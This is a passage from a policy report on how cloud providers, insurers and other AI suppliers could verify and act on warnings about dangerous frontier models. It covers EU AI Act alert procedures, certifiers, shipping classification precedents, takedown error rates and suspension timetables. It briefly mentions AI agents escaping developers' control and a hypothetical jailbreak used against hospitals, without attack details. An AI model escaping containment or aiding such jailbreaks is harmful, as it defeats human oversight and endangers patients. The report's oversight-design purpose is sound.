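The order does not let any of these agencies veto a model. Tech Policy Press reports that the text rules out using it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Commerce Department could still act against Fable 5 ten days later because it used export law instead. A federal tester's opinion can therefore have drastic consequences even though the tester has no power to issue orders.

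### How the EU's scientific panel issues an alert

The European Union has the most complete procedure for acting on experts' suspicions. Its AI Act set up a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models. The panel can send the office a formal warning called a qualified alert.

The panel has 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms, according to the European Commission. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* bars members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish their interests. Some conflicts would remain, since the panel might have to judge a finding by Gleave's own organization.

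An alert goes through these steps:

1. **Preparing the case.** Members can start on their own initiative. They need reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. Those conditions cover the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.
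2. **Gathering evidence.** At least three members can ask for a hearing. If the member leading a task wants a developer's documents, a third of the panel must agree, which means 20 of the 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate.
3. **Voting.** A majority of all members must support the alert. That means 31 votes, however many members take part.
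4. **Sending the alert.** The panel uses a secure channel. The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and include anything else the panel considers relevant.
5. **Deciding what to do.** The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to open an inquiry or close the matter. If it asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until it gets an answer.

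The European Commission's text of *Article 90* sets a low standard, "reason to suspect". It resembles the police standard of reasonable suspicion and suits an alert that leads only to further checks. The majority vote is a harder test, because a member with strong evidence of a dangerous jailbreak would still have to persuade 30 colleagues, many of them specialists in other subjects.

If the AI Office acts on an alert, it must first inform the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission can then demand documents or evaluate the model. Under *Article 92*, it can require access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, who may come from the panel.

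Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then ask the developer for safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but the article requires only that these steps be necessary and appropriate. EU law's general rule of proportionality would presumably require stronger evidence for a recall than for a patch. The developer can avoid such measures by offering commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

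This procedure divides the four tasks quite well. The panel identifies the danger, appointed experts can repeat the test, and the Commission chooses the restriction. But grading has no common scale, and the Commission sends its requests to the developer. A cloud provider would learn of a recall from the developer, its customer, much as Amazon learned from Anthropic of Fable 5's withdrawal.

### No public sign of an alert

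By late November 2026, the Commission had announced no qualified alert on its main pages about the panel. The panel could have issued one confidentially, because the rules on what it must publish cover its opinions and recommendations but don't expressly mention alerts, and its members may not reveal confidential information.

The panel has had some influence without one. After a special meeting on 9 October about AI agents escaping their developers' control, it gave the AI Office questions to put to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

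These questions may face a legal objection. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but would once a model escaped and affected the EU market. If a court disagreed, the panel's procedure would help little with findings about models still in training.

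The European system also depends heavily on what developers disclose. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to independently verify claims about computing power and test results. Cloud providers' usage records could help verify the claims about computing power.

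A supplier that builds products on a developer's general-purpose model may have another way to start an inquiry. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that such companies can complain to the Commission if they suspect that the developer has broken the Act. Amazon might qualify where it builds its own products on Claude. An insurer, or a cloud provider that only rents machines to a developer, probably would not.

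### Private auditors and embedded evaluators

California legislators have considered two bills on private certifiers, described here in their 2025 versions. SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General approve private organisations, which could then certify developers and withdraw certificates. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would have taken complaints about their conduct.

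Neither bill, in those versions, gave suppliers a role in the procedure. SB 813 might still have helped them indirectly, because an insurer or cloud provider could have required a certificate in its contracts with developers. But if several approved organisations compete for developers' business, a developer can choose the least demanding one.

Illinois' SB 315 goes further by placing duties on outside evaluators. But incident reports under the bill go to the authorities, so a supplier would need its own agreement with the developer to learn what an evaluator had found.

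The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, provides for auditors but has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press and Forbes describe commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord doesn't appear to require auditors to tell suppliers anything, but two signatories, Google and Nvidia, are suppliers and could ask the others to share their audit reports as a condition of doing business.

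Earlier that month Dario Amodei had called for embedded evaluators, who would work for an outside organisation but sit inside the developer. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could authenticate a finding much faster than METR's visitors could at OpenAI, because she would already know where the records were. However, working every day alongside the people she was assessing might make her less independent. Neither company appears to have promised to let embedded evaluators speak to suppliers.

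The table compares the candidates. The entries for private auditors and embedded evaluators are partly guesses, because much depends on contracts that companies haven't published.

| Candidate | Independence | Access | Speed | Power over the developer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Separate from developers, but needs their cooperation | Models, sometimes without safeguards | Hours for some jailbreaks, longer for a full study | None | British taxpayers |
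| CAISI | Answers to the Commerce Secretary | Models, under voluntary agreements | Under three weeks for Fable 5's safeguards | None of its own | US taxpayers |
| EU panel and AI Office | Members may not work for developers | Documents, models and source code, on legal demand | Two weeks to assess an alert, then longer | Fines, restriction or recall | EU budget |
| Private auditor | Usually depends on developers for business | Whatever the contract or statute allows | Often a fixed timetable | None | Usually the developer |
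| Embedded evaluator | Works among the people she assesses | Potentially the best | Potentially hours | None | Unclear |

The EU pays panel members fees when they lead or contribute to tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fees for alerts they begin themselves. A member who suspects a danger that the office has overlooked must therefore investigate it without pay.

No candidate is strong in every column, so a supplier would do best to combine them. An embedded evaluator could authenticate the security firm's logs, AISI could repeat the attack, and a group that excludes the developer and its rivals could grade it. This works only if the evaluator and AISI are free to share their findings with the supplier. Shipping companies and their insurers solved this disclosure problem long ago.

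### Ship classification societies

A marine insurer can't inspect a distant ship every time it renews a policy, so it relies on a classification society, a private organisation that sets technical rules for ships and checks that each one meets them. Lloyd's Register, the oldest, began in 1760 when insurers and merchants at a London coffee house wanted a common record of ships' condition. Its first surviving register graded hulls A, E, I, O or U, and equipment good, middling or bad.

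Today a society approves a ship's plans, watches its construction and surveys it every year, with a much fuller survey every five years. If the surveyor finds a defect, the society can set a deadline for repairs. If the owner misses the deadline, the society may suspend the ship's class and then withdraw it. About a dozen leading societies belong to an international association, and together they class over 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage.

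Under standard London terms for insuring hulls, a policy ends automatically if the classification society suspends or withdraws the ship's class, unless the insurers agree otherwise. The insurer therefore doesn't have to judge the state of the hull. If the ship is at sea, the cover normally continues until the next port, so that the crew isn't left uninsured during the voyage.

AI suppliers could copy this clause. A cloud contract might require the provider to stop hosting a model if a certifier withdraws its approval, with a short period for hospitals and other critical users to switch. The contract would name the certifier and set out the consequences of its decision in advance.

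Shipping insurers also have a way to deal with confidentiality. P&I clubs, the mutual insurers that cover shipowners' liabilities, commonly require each owner to authorise its classification society to give the club information about the ship. A cloud provider or insurer could likewise require an AI developer to let its auditor or embedded evaluator answer questions about a specific finding. This would not require a new law, although the developer might insist that the provider keep the developer's trade secrets from any team building a competing model.

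Classification societies have a mixed record. The insurer Allianz counts more than 200 large ships lost each year in the early 1990s and 27 in 2024. The societies deserve some of the credit for the decline, but so do better navigation, newer ships and stricter port inspections, and we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

The failures are easier to trace. The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. The year before, its owner had moved it from the French classification society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA. French courts convicted RINA, the oil company Total and others of causing pollution, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. The American Bureau of Shipping had inspected another old tanker, the *Prestige*, about six months before it broke up off Spain in 2002. Spain sued the society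 in New York and lost because the court found too little evidence that the society had been reckless.

The *Nicholas H* shows the pressure a surveyor can face when the shipowner pays the fee. In 1986 cracks appeared in the ship's hull while it was carrying cargo across the Atlantic. A surveyor from the Japanese classification society NKK first wanted permanent repairs but accepted temporary ones after the shipowner objected. The ship sank about a week later. The House of Lords decided in 1995 that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care. They couldn't recover their loss from the surveyor or the society, although they had trusted the surveyor's certificate.

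Courts have reasons to protect classification societies from liability. After the cruise ship *Sundancer* struck a rock and sank in 1984, its owner sought $264 million from the American Bureau of Shipping, which had charged $85,000. No society could offer surveys at that price if it also had to insure the ship. The gap between fee and liability would be even larger for an AI certifier, which might charge a few hundred thousand dollars to assess a model that later caused billions in losses. If the certifier were fully liable, it would probably refuse the work or call every model dangerous.

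Shipping has found partial remedies that don't rely on lawsuits by victims. The leading classification societies agreed that an owner who switches societies must still finish any outstanding repairs, which makes it harder to escape a strict surveyor. European port inspectors publish how often each society's ships have serious defects that the society should have caught. The EU can fine a society up to 5% of its turnover or stop recognising its certificates. AI does not yet have an equivalent of these port inspectors, who board ships uninvited and find out which certificates were wrong.

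Hulls are also much easier to certify than models. A surveyor can measure the thickness of steel and knows roughly how fast it rusts. An AI developer can change a model's safeguards overnight, and an outsider can discover a new jailbreak at any time. A yearly certificate for a model would therefore mean little. Suppliers need something closer to the survey a ship gets after damage, when someone has reported a crack and the surveyor must decide whether the ship can sail.

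### Delay, capture and silence

Waiting for a certifier gives attackers time. In the earlier example of a jailbreak that could cause a $10 billion loss, the supplier could justify waiting just under four days for a second test. The EU procedure can't meet that deadline unless the AI Office works much faster than its rules require. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the office made its first formal requests to developers on 29 August, more than six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a trade association for small technology companies that called Europe's initial response "silence". The AI Office had gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, so the next case may go faster.

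The supplier can reduce the delay by asking separately whether the logs are genuine and how severe the problem is. Someone with access to the developer's records could confirm within a day that the logs were genuine, which would be enough to justify blocking the technique while a laboratory assessed the severity. Certification is most useful before an expensive restriction, because a mistake there does the most damage.

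Capture is a harder problem, because developers control access to their models and usually pay private auditors. Very few organisations have the skill to test frontier systems. A certifier that offended three developers might have no customers left. Government bodies face other pressures. CAISI, for example, is part of a department that promotes American industry.

There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working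 under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

Cloud providers and insurers could set up a similar fund, collect a fee from every frontier developer and let an administrator assign the certifier. Random assignment would help less than it did in Gujarat, because there are only a handful of qualified testers and a developer would soon be assigned the same ones again. Repeated measurements might matter more, because a certifier that knew another laboratory would check one grade in five would have a strong reason to get all of them right.

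A supplier might also use the certifier as an excuse to do nothing, and keep selling a profitable model on the grounds that nobody had confirmed the danger. That excuse would be especially weak if the certifier had never looked at the finding, which might often happen with AISI because it isn't obliged to respond to suppliers.

A certifier's silence is sometimes evidence, but usually weak evidence. Suppose a first test has raised the probability of danger to 15%. The supplier expects the certifier to stay silent for a week in 30% of cases where the danger is real and 60% of cases where it isn't. A week's silence then lowers the probability to about 8%. That is still twice the 4% threshold for suspending the model in the earlier example, so the supplier should suspend it unless a less disruptive step would be enough. If the certifier is equally likely to stay silent either way, perhaps because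 it is short of staff, the probability stays at 15%.

The supplier's contract could require the certifier to report by a fixed date that it confirmed the finding, tested the finding but could not confirm it, or could not run a proper test. The third option would help prevent a lack of access from being mistaken for evidence against the finding. If the certifier missed the deadline, the supplier would have to make its own decision and record its reasons, along with what it stood to earn by leaving the model on sale.

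## Procedures that limit false alarms

A supplier that must decide without a certifier can still guard against mistakes like Google Cloud's suspension of Railway. The table lists eight steps in the order a cloud provider would reach them. The proposed delays apply to an urgent finding about a model already on sale.

| Step | Error it mainly reduces | Delay it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Written evidence | False alarms, and misses that result from vague warnings | An hour or two |
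| Notice to the developer | Both, because the developer may explain the result or fix the flaw | None, if the provider keeps working |
| Time to reply | False alarms | A day |
| Replication | False alarms | One to three days |
| Narrowest adequate restriction | The damage a false alarm does | An hour or so, to compare the options |
| Expiry date | How long a false alarm lasts | None |
| Appeal | False alarms, and misses too if the reporter can appeal | None, if the restriction stays in force meanwhile |
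| Published record | Later errors of both kinds | None |

A chipmaker considering next month's delivery, or an insurer considering a renewal, can allow more time for each step.

### Written evidence and false claims

American copyright law provides the largest body of evidence on private companies that act on strangers' written claims. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a film studio that finds a pirated copy on a website can send the site a takedown notice. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the notice must identify the film and the copy, give contact details, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. To qualify for a safe harbour from damages for its users' infringement, the site must remove the copy quickly and then notify the user who posted it. Loren (2011) points out that no neutral party assesses the claim, and that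 the safe harbour encourages sites to comply automatically.

Many of these notices are faulty. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, had law students check a random sample from more than 108 million requests, most of them to Google's web search. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity. That share includes requests that a court might have upheld, such as those that raised a possible fair use defence. One in 25 requests was plainly mistaken, because the page didn't match the work that the sender said it had copied.

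The requests in that sample all seemed to come from automated systems, but requests sent by people had problems more often. In a second sample, of requests about Google's image search, 70% raised serious questions. One person had sent 53% of the requests in this second sample, and all of hers were probably invalid. Without hers, about 36% of the requests raised serious questions.

Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the press applied the 30% figure to all takedown requests, although the sample consisted mainly of requests to Google. The objection is fair, but the figure still describes requests to the company that received the most. Google also helped pay for the research, though Urban and colleagues state that no funder directed it.

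Google acted on 97.5% of requests at the time, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*. If that rate applied to the requests in the sample, Google acted on at least nine in ten of the questionable ones. Sites had little reason to resist, because damages for infringement can reach $150,000 per work, while a user whose material a site wrongly removes has little prospect of winning anything. One company told Urban and colleagues that each decision to reject a notice meant "betting the company".

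AI suppliers have the opposite incentive, because they risk little by ignoring a warning. But if Congress gave them a safe harbour only if they acted on every formally valid warning, they would probably start to behave like Google's search engine.

The number of removal requests has since grown sharply. Google's search engine received more than five billion in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Microsoft accepted 99.71% of the roughly 255 million web addresses that copyright owners asked it to remove from Bing in the first half of 2026, not counting requests it had rejected in a preliminary check. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, describes in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) one company that sent 838 unusable reports in six months, many of them AI-generated and about material Automattic did not host. Automattic suspects that such senders are paid for each report,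 whether or not it is valid.

A cloud provider will get far fewer warnings about frontier models, so its staff can read them all. It should ask each sender for the exact model version, the prompts, dated logs and the number of failed attempts. These are hard to supply without having run the test, so they prove much more than a signed statement of good faith. The provider should also ask who is paying the sender.

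Restricting who can complain also reduces abuse. From July to December 2023, YouTube judged 6.17% of the removal requests on its public form abusive and another 6.48% invalid. Abuse was under 1% in the tools open only to selected copyright owners. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms to give priority to "trusted flaggers", which are officially approved expert bodies (*All DSA Articles*). A cloud provider could offer AISI and a few established laboratories a fast channel, but it must also keep one open to everyone, because a whistleblower is almost always a first-time sender, and companies in the Urban study trusted first-time senders least.

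### Penalties for false warnings

American law punishes few false takedown notices. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that something infringes copyright can owe damages and legal fees, but courts have held that an honest belief is enough to avoid liability, even if it is poorly researched. The sender declares under penalty of perjury only that she may act for the copyright owner, not that her complaint is true. Urban and colleagues found that companies rarely sue because they could recover only losses they can prove. In one of the few successful suits, a federal court in 2015 awarded Automattic and a student journalist about $25,000 from a man who had used a false notice to remove an interview and never appeared to defend the case.

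The Digital Services Act relies on suspension instead of damages. Article 23, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to warn people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. This is cheap and doesn't require a court. However, the rule doesn't address a single damaging lie, and it doesn't apply to companies that only rent out machines.

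For warnings about AI, combining penalties for false reports with less attention to frequent complainers would work better than either alone. A reporter who invents logs should pay for the harm. The Urban study's stronger proposal, which would put the substance of a notice under penalty of perjury, suits that case. But reporters should not be liable for honest mistakes, since researchers who fear a lawsuit will keep quiet about real dangers. A provider also shouldn't ignore a frequent complainer completely, although a website can, because a missed jailbreak could kill people, while a missed film only costs a studio some sales. It would be safer to move the complainer's reports down the queue and ask for better proof.

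### Notice and a day to reply

Under copyright law, a user learns of a complaint only after the site has removed the material, and may then send a counter-notice. If the site accepts it, the material stays down for another 10 to 14 business days to give the copyright owner time to sue.

Very few people use this procedure. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* for the first half of 2025 apparently records four counter-notices and appeals, compared with 54,357 copyright reports that the company acted on. Most companies in the Urban study received no counter-notices or only a handful a year. A user who files one has to give their name and address to the complainant, which may be a film studio, and risks being sued.

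A lack of complaints is poor evidence that a removal was right. In YouTube's automated system for matching videos to copyrighted works, which produced over a billion claims in six months, uploaders disputed about 0.4%. Two thirds of those disputes succeeded, because the claimant withdrew or failed to answer in time. People who dispute a claim probably have better cases than those who don't, so the two-thirds rate can't be applied to all claims. Still, YouTube could not have learned its error rate by counting disputes.

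An AI developer has lawyers and will not be too frightened to object, but it would lose money while it waited for a mistaken suspension to be lifted. If it lost $200 million a week, a wait of ten business days would cost it $400 million. A cloud provider should therefore notify the developer before suspending a model and send the evidence with the notice. If the company source who described a 90-minute deadline was right, officials gave Anthropic neither the evidence nor much time in June.

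A day is long enough for the developer to check its logs, run the prompts and say whether other models give the same answers. It will often be too short for a full investigation, so the provider should ask narrow questions, such as whether the developer's monitoring catches the attack, whether anyone else has used the technique and when the developer could fix the vulnerability.

Notifying the developer may prevent more harm than anything else the provider does, because the developer can block a jailbreak everywhere, while the provider controls only its own service. If a whistleblower accuses managers of hiding records, the provider should preserve the billing data and logs it already holds before sending the notice. The notice should leave out the whistleblower's name and other identifying details.

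Replication can start during the reply period. The notice should ask the developer to keep the reported version of the model available to the testers, because changing it could spoil the replication, whether deliberately or by accident. A laboratory that failed to repeat the attack on a changed model could not tell whether the first tester was wrong or the developer had fixed the flaw.

### Narrow and temporary restrictions

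Browser makers have a power much like a cloud provider's. A browser accepts that a site belongs to a particular bank only if a certificate authority, a company that checks who controls websites, has issued it a digital certificate. If a browser maker stops trusting an authority, the browser shows security warnings on sites the authority certified, and the authority soon loses all its business.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced on 27 June that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large authority.

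Google said Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates because of the company's long failure to meet compliance standards, after a series of incident reports, according to TechRadar's *Google Chrome is dropping support for a key privacy system*. Certificates that Entrust had already issued would keep working until they expired. Google moved the cut-off from 1 November to 12 November to match a Chrome release. An earlier version of Google's post also described a setting that let administrators simulate the change and see what would break.

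Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had even longer. In March 2017 Google engineers wrote on a public mailing list that an inquiry into 127 suspect certificates had grown to cover at least 30,000. Symantec called the larger number exaggerated and stood by 127. After months of public argument, Google stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in two stages, in April and October 2018. By then Symantec had sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, which replaced customers' certificates.

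A cloud provider could refuse new customers for a suspect model while existing customers move away. This would be a suitable response to a developer's long record of broken safety commitments. It would do little about a jailbreak, because an attacker may already have an account. To keep the restriction narrow in that case, the provider could filter the technique or suspend access for everyone except vetted hospitals and security teams.

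The browser makers' decisions had no expiry date, and a certificate authority that wanted to return had to earn trust again. Restrictions on AI models should lapse automatically, because a developer can repair a safeguard in days and a rival's release can make a jailbreak irrelevant. For example, a suspension could end after seven days unless a manager renewed it on evidence that the danger remained. The provider would need to schedule that review when it imposed the suspension, or the suspension could lapse during a real danger because nobody was available to review it.

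### Appeals and public records

People who had no part in the original decision should hear the appeal and rule within about two days. The restriction would normally stay in force meanwhile, so the developer could not use an appeal to put the model back on sale. Copyright owners complained to Urban and colleagues that piracy sites used counter-notices this way, to get removed material restored. One owner had received seven counter-notices in two years, five of them from Russian or Ukrainian sites that knew the owner would not sue in those countries.

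The reporter also needs a right to appeal. If only the developer can challenge a decision, appeals will correct false alarms but not missed dangers. Research on copyright has the same gap. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) lists many studies of wrongful removal but notes a shortage of data on sites that fail to remove what the law requires. A cloud provider therefore can't use these studies to estimate how many real dangers it would miss by demanding more proof.

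Browser makers keep better records. Certificate authorities report their own mistakes on a public forum, where volunteers and engineers from rival companies question them. Anyone could follow the dispute over Symantec's certificates and compare both sides' figures. A similar public debate would have been useful in the case of Fable 5.

A cloud provider should publish the finding, who confirmed it, how the developer replied, which restriction followed and when it ended. It can withhold the prompts until the developer has fixed the flaw. It should also count the warnings it dismissed and check after six months whether any were right. Publication comes too late to change the original decision, but it would help later suppliers estimate how often such warnings are right, which they now have to guess.

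### When restriction must come first

In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue a false certificate for Google's websites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but didn't tell the browser makers. In late August a user in Iran noticed a warning in Chrome and asked about it on a Google forum. Google and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, moved to cut off DigiNotar within about a day, without waiting for its reply, and the company was bankrupt within a month. Investigators later counted 531 false certificates and found signs that attackers had used the Google one against some 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran.

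Browser makers were right to act quickly against DigiNotar, for reasons that were absent with Entrust. Anyone could verify the false certificate, attackers were already using it, and DigiNotar had concealed the break-in and could not list everything the intruder had issued. Even so, the browser makers made temporary exceptions. Mozilla at first exempted certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government, until an audit undermined confidence in those too. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request.

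Under a workable rule for AI, a provider may restrict a model before hearing from its developer only if the harm it expects to prevent while awaiting a reply exceeds the cost of the restriction over that time. In the earlier example of a possible $10 billion loss, one positive test raised the probability of danger to 15%, and a suspension cost $200 million a week and averted half the loss. If attackers would do the damage evenly over 30 days, waiting a day would allow about $25 million of avoidable harm on average. Suspending the model for that day would cost about $29 million, so the provider should hear from the developer first. If attackers were already at work and would finish within three days, waiting a day would allow $250 million of harm, so the provider should suspend the model immediately.

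A provider should impose an emergency restriction only after its own staff have checked at least one piece of the evidence, such as the attack code or a victim's logs. The restriction should expire after 72 hours unless the provider has considered the developer's reply by then. Without that time limit, a provider could avoid every other step by calling each finding an emergency.

### What false alarms do to later warnings

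A false alarm may also do harm long after the supplier has lifted the restriction, if people take the next warning less seriously. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) tested for this effect using data on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. In areas where the false-alarm ratio (the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed) was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people than otherwise expected and injured between 14% and 32% more.

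Simmons and Sutter inferred from casualties that people ignored warnings, after allowing for factors such as the strength of the storm. Areas with many false alarms may differ in ways they could not measure, and they did not observe how people responded to warnings. Trainor and colleagues (2015) supplied some of that evidence by surveying about 800 people. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, even though they had little idea how high their county's false-alarm ratio was.

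Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they would take shelter. Those who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would. But people may act differently when a siren sounds.

In a laboratory experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a computer program that sometimes gave false alarms. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of frost helped more.

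Together, these studies make it likely that many false alarms weaken later responses, but not that one or two would. The effect could be stronger on AI suppliers than on households, because a few professional teams would receive all the warnings and remember who had been wrong. LeClerc and Joslyn's result also suggests an easy remedy. A provider announcing a suspension could say, for example, that it puts the chance of real danger at 15%. Customers would then know that such suspensions will usually prove unnecessary, and have less reason to feel misled when one does.

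### The case against more procedure

A serious objection to all the procedures listed is that each day of checking gives an attacker another day. In the example above, each day of delay costs $25 million on average, so ten days would cost $250 million. Exposing every false alarm would save only $170 million in needless suspensions, so even a perfect procedure would have to finish within a week, and an imperfect one sooner. Imposing a filter at the start reduces the cost of waiting. If the filter averts 30% of the loss and a suspension would avert 50%, each further day costs only about $10 million.

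A provider that wants to keep a profitable customer could also use the eight steps to delay acting, asking for one more log and then one more test. Such delays can be long. As a browser maker, Google acted against the certificate issuer Entrust only after years of incident reports, and many sites were still using Symantec's old certificates more than a year after Google publicly raised its doubts.

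The developer can also cause delays. It may request an extension, send thousands of pages just before the deadline, or insist that trade secrets prevent it from answering. It may also fix only the prompt in the report and declare the matter closed while similar prompts still work.

Fixed deadlines deal with most of this. When the provider asks for more information, its clock should keep running, unlike the clock for the EU's qualified alerts. If the developer doesn't reply, the provider should proceed on the evidence it has. If the provider misses its deadline, the decision should pass automatically to a named executive, who must either restrict the model or sign a statement of reasons for leaving it on sale.

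Even with these rules, procedures that limit false alarms will cause providers to miss some real dangers. A provider that requires replication will sometimes still be waiting for a laboratory to confirm a finding while a hospital loses its records. The procedures are justified only where they prevent more harm than they allow.

### A timetable for one severe finding

Suppose the security firm from the earlier example writes to a cloud provider about the hospital jailbreak. The firm rates the jailbreak CJS-3 (high) on Anthropic's draft scale, and nobody has seen an attack yet.

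| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The firm sends its prompts, logs, model version and number of failed attempts |
| Monday, 11 a.m. | The provider forwards the evidence to the developer and asks for a reply within 24 hours |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | The provider's engineers reproduce the attack in seven of ten tries and impose a seven-day filter on the technique |
| Tuesday, 11 a.m. | The developer replies that cheaper models can write the same code |
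| Tuesday to Thursday | An independent laboratory repeats the attack, tries variants and gives the cheaper models the same task |
| Thursday, noon | The provider decides whether to suspend the model for a week |
| Saturday, noon | If the developer appealed at once, a separate team rules on the appeal |
| The next Thursday, noon | The suspension ends unless the provider renews it |
| A month later | The provider publishes the record, without any prompts that still work |

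The engineers' test on Monday would already justify a suspension under the cost-loss rule. But the earlier calculation left about four days for a second test, and Thursday noon is within that time.

Because of the developer's reply, the laboratory tests the cheaper models as well as the attack. Without the reply, it might only have confirmed that the attack works, which nobody disputes. If the cheaper models fail at the task and the attack succeeds again, the provider suspends the model but exempts hospitals that use it to find flaws in their own systems. If the cheaper models succeed as often, a suspension would achieve almost nothing, so the provider leaves the model on sale and can let the filter lapse the following Monday.

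If a hospital reports an attack on Tuesday night and its logs match the firm's, the provider suspends the model that night. The laboratory continues its tests, and the provider has until Friday night to consider the developer's reply and decide whether to keep the model suspended.

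## Warnings from competitors, and refusals agreed between companies

The email about the hospital jailbreak could come from a rival AI company instead of a security firm. The cloud provider that receives it may also compete with the developer, own part of it, or both. Companies in this position have sometimes used safety rules to keep a rival out of the market. But people with money at stake have also exposed dangers that nobody else had looked for.

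### Investors, suppliers and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply AI developers, invest in them and compete with them. Nvidia supplies chips to nearly the whole industry and publishes its own open models. The table lists the largest known stakes, based on company announcements, court filings and press reports. Amounts marked "up to" depend on conditions, so the supplier may not have paid them in full.

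| Supplier | Stakes in developers | Its own models |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $13 billion invested in Anthropic, and up to $50 billion promised to OpenAI in February 2026 | Nova |
| Google | About 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, and up to $40 billion more promised in April 2026 | Gemini |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, and up to $5 billion promised to Anthropic that November | MAI |
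| Nvidia | $30 billion promised to OpenAI in February 2026, and up to $10 billion promised to Anthropic in November 2025 | Nemotron |

These interests conflict. Amazon profits when Anthropic grows, because it is an investor and because Anthropic trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's own chips, as The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* points out. But Amazon may also profit if customers leave Claude for Nova or OpenAI's models.

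A supplier's investment in a developer can make its warning more credible. Herrera and Nolan report that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round before June 2026, so a 5% stake would have been worth about $48 billion. If a warning cut Anthropic's value by 2%, a supplier with that stake would lose almost $1 billion, probably far more than it would earn from a few customers who switched to its own model. It would have little financial reason to invent the danger, though it might do so to please officials who disliked the developer.

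A competitor has engineers who understand frontier models and a strong reason to search a rival's product for faults, so it may find real dangers that a neutral researcher would miss. The competitor's interest in seeing its rival restricted doesn't show that its warning is false or was sent in bad faith. The supplier needs to know how likely the competitor would have been to send the same warning if there were no danger.

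### Cheap warnings and checkable ones

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a biased expert can communicate by words alone. The expert in their model knows something that the decision-maker doesn't, wants a somewhat different decision, and faces no penalty for lying.

Suppose a jailbreak's seriousness is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and the supplier wants a restriction of matching strength. A competitor reports the seriousness to the supplier, but always wants the restriction to be 10 points stronger. If the supplier believed the competitor's numbers, the competitor would add 10 to each, so the supplier can't take them literally.

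At best, the competitor can credibly say only whether the jailbreak's seriousness is above or below 30. The supplier then sets the restriction at the middle of the reported range, which is 15 if the seriousness is below 30 and 65 if it is above. If the true figure is exactly 30, the competitor would like a restriction of 40, which is 25 points from both. Below 30 it prefers the milder restriction and above 30 the stronger one, so it has no reason to lie about which range the jailbreak falls in. But if it wants the restriction to be 25 or more points too strong, the supplier can learn nothing from what it says.

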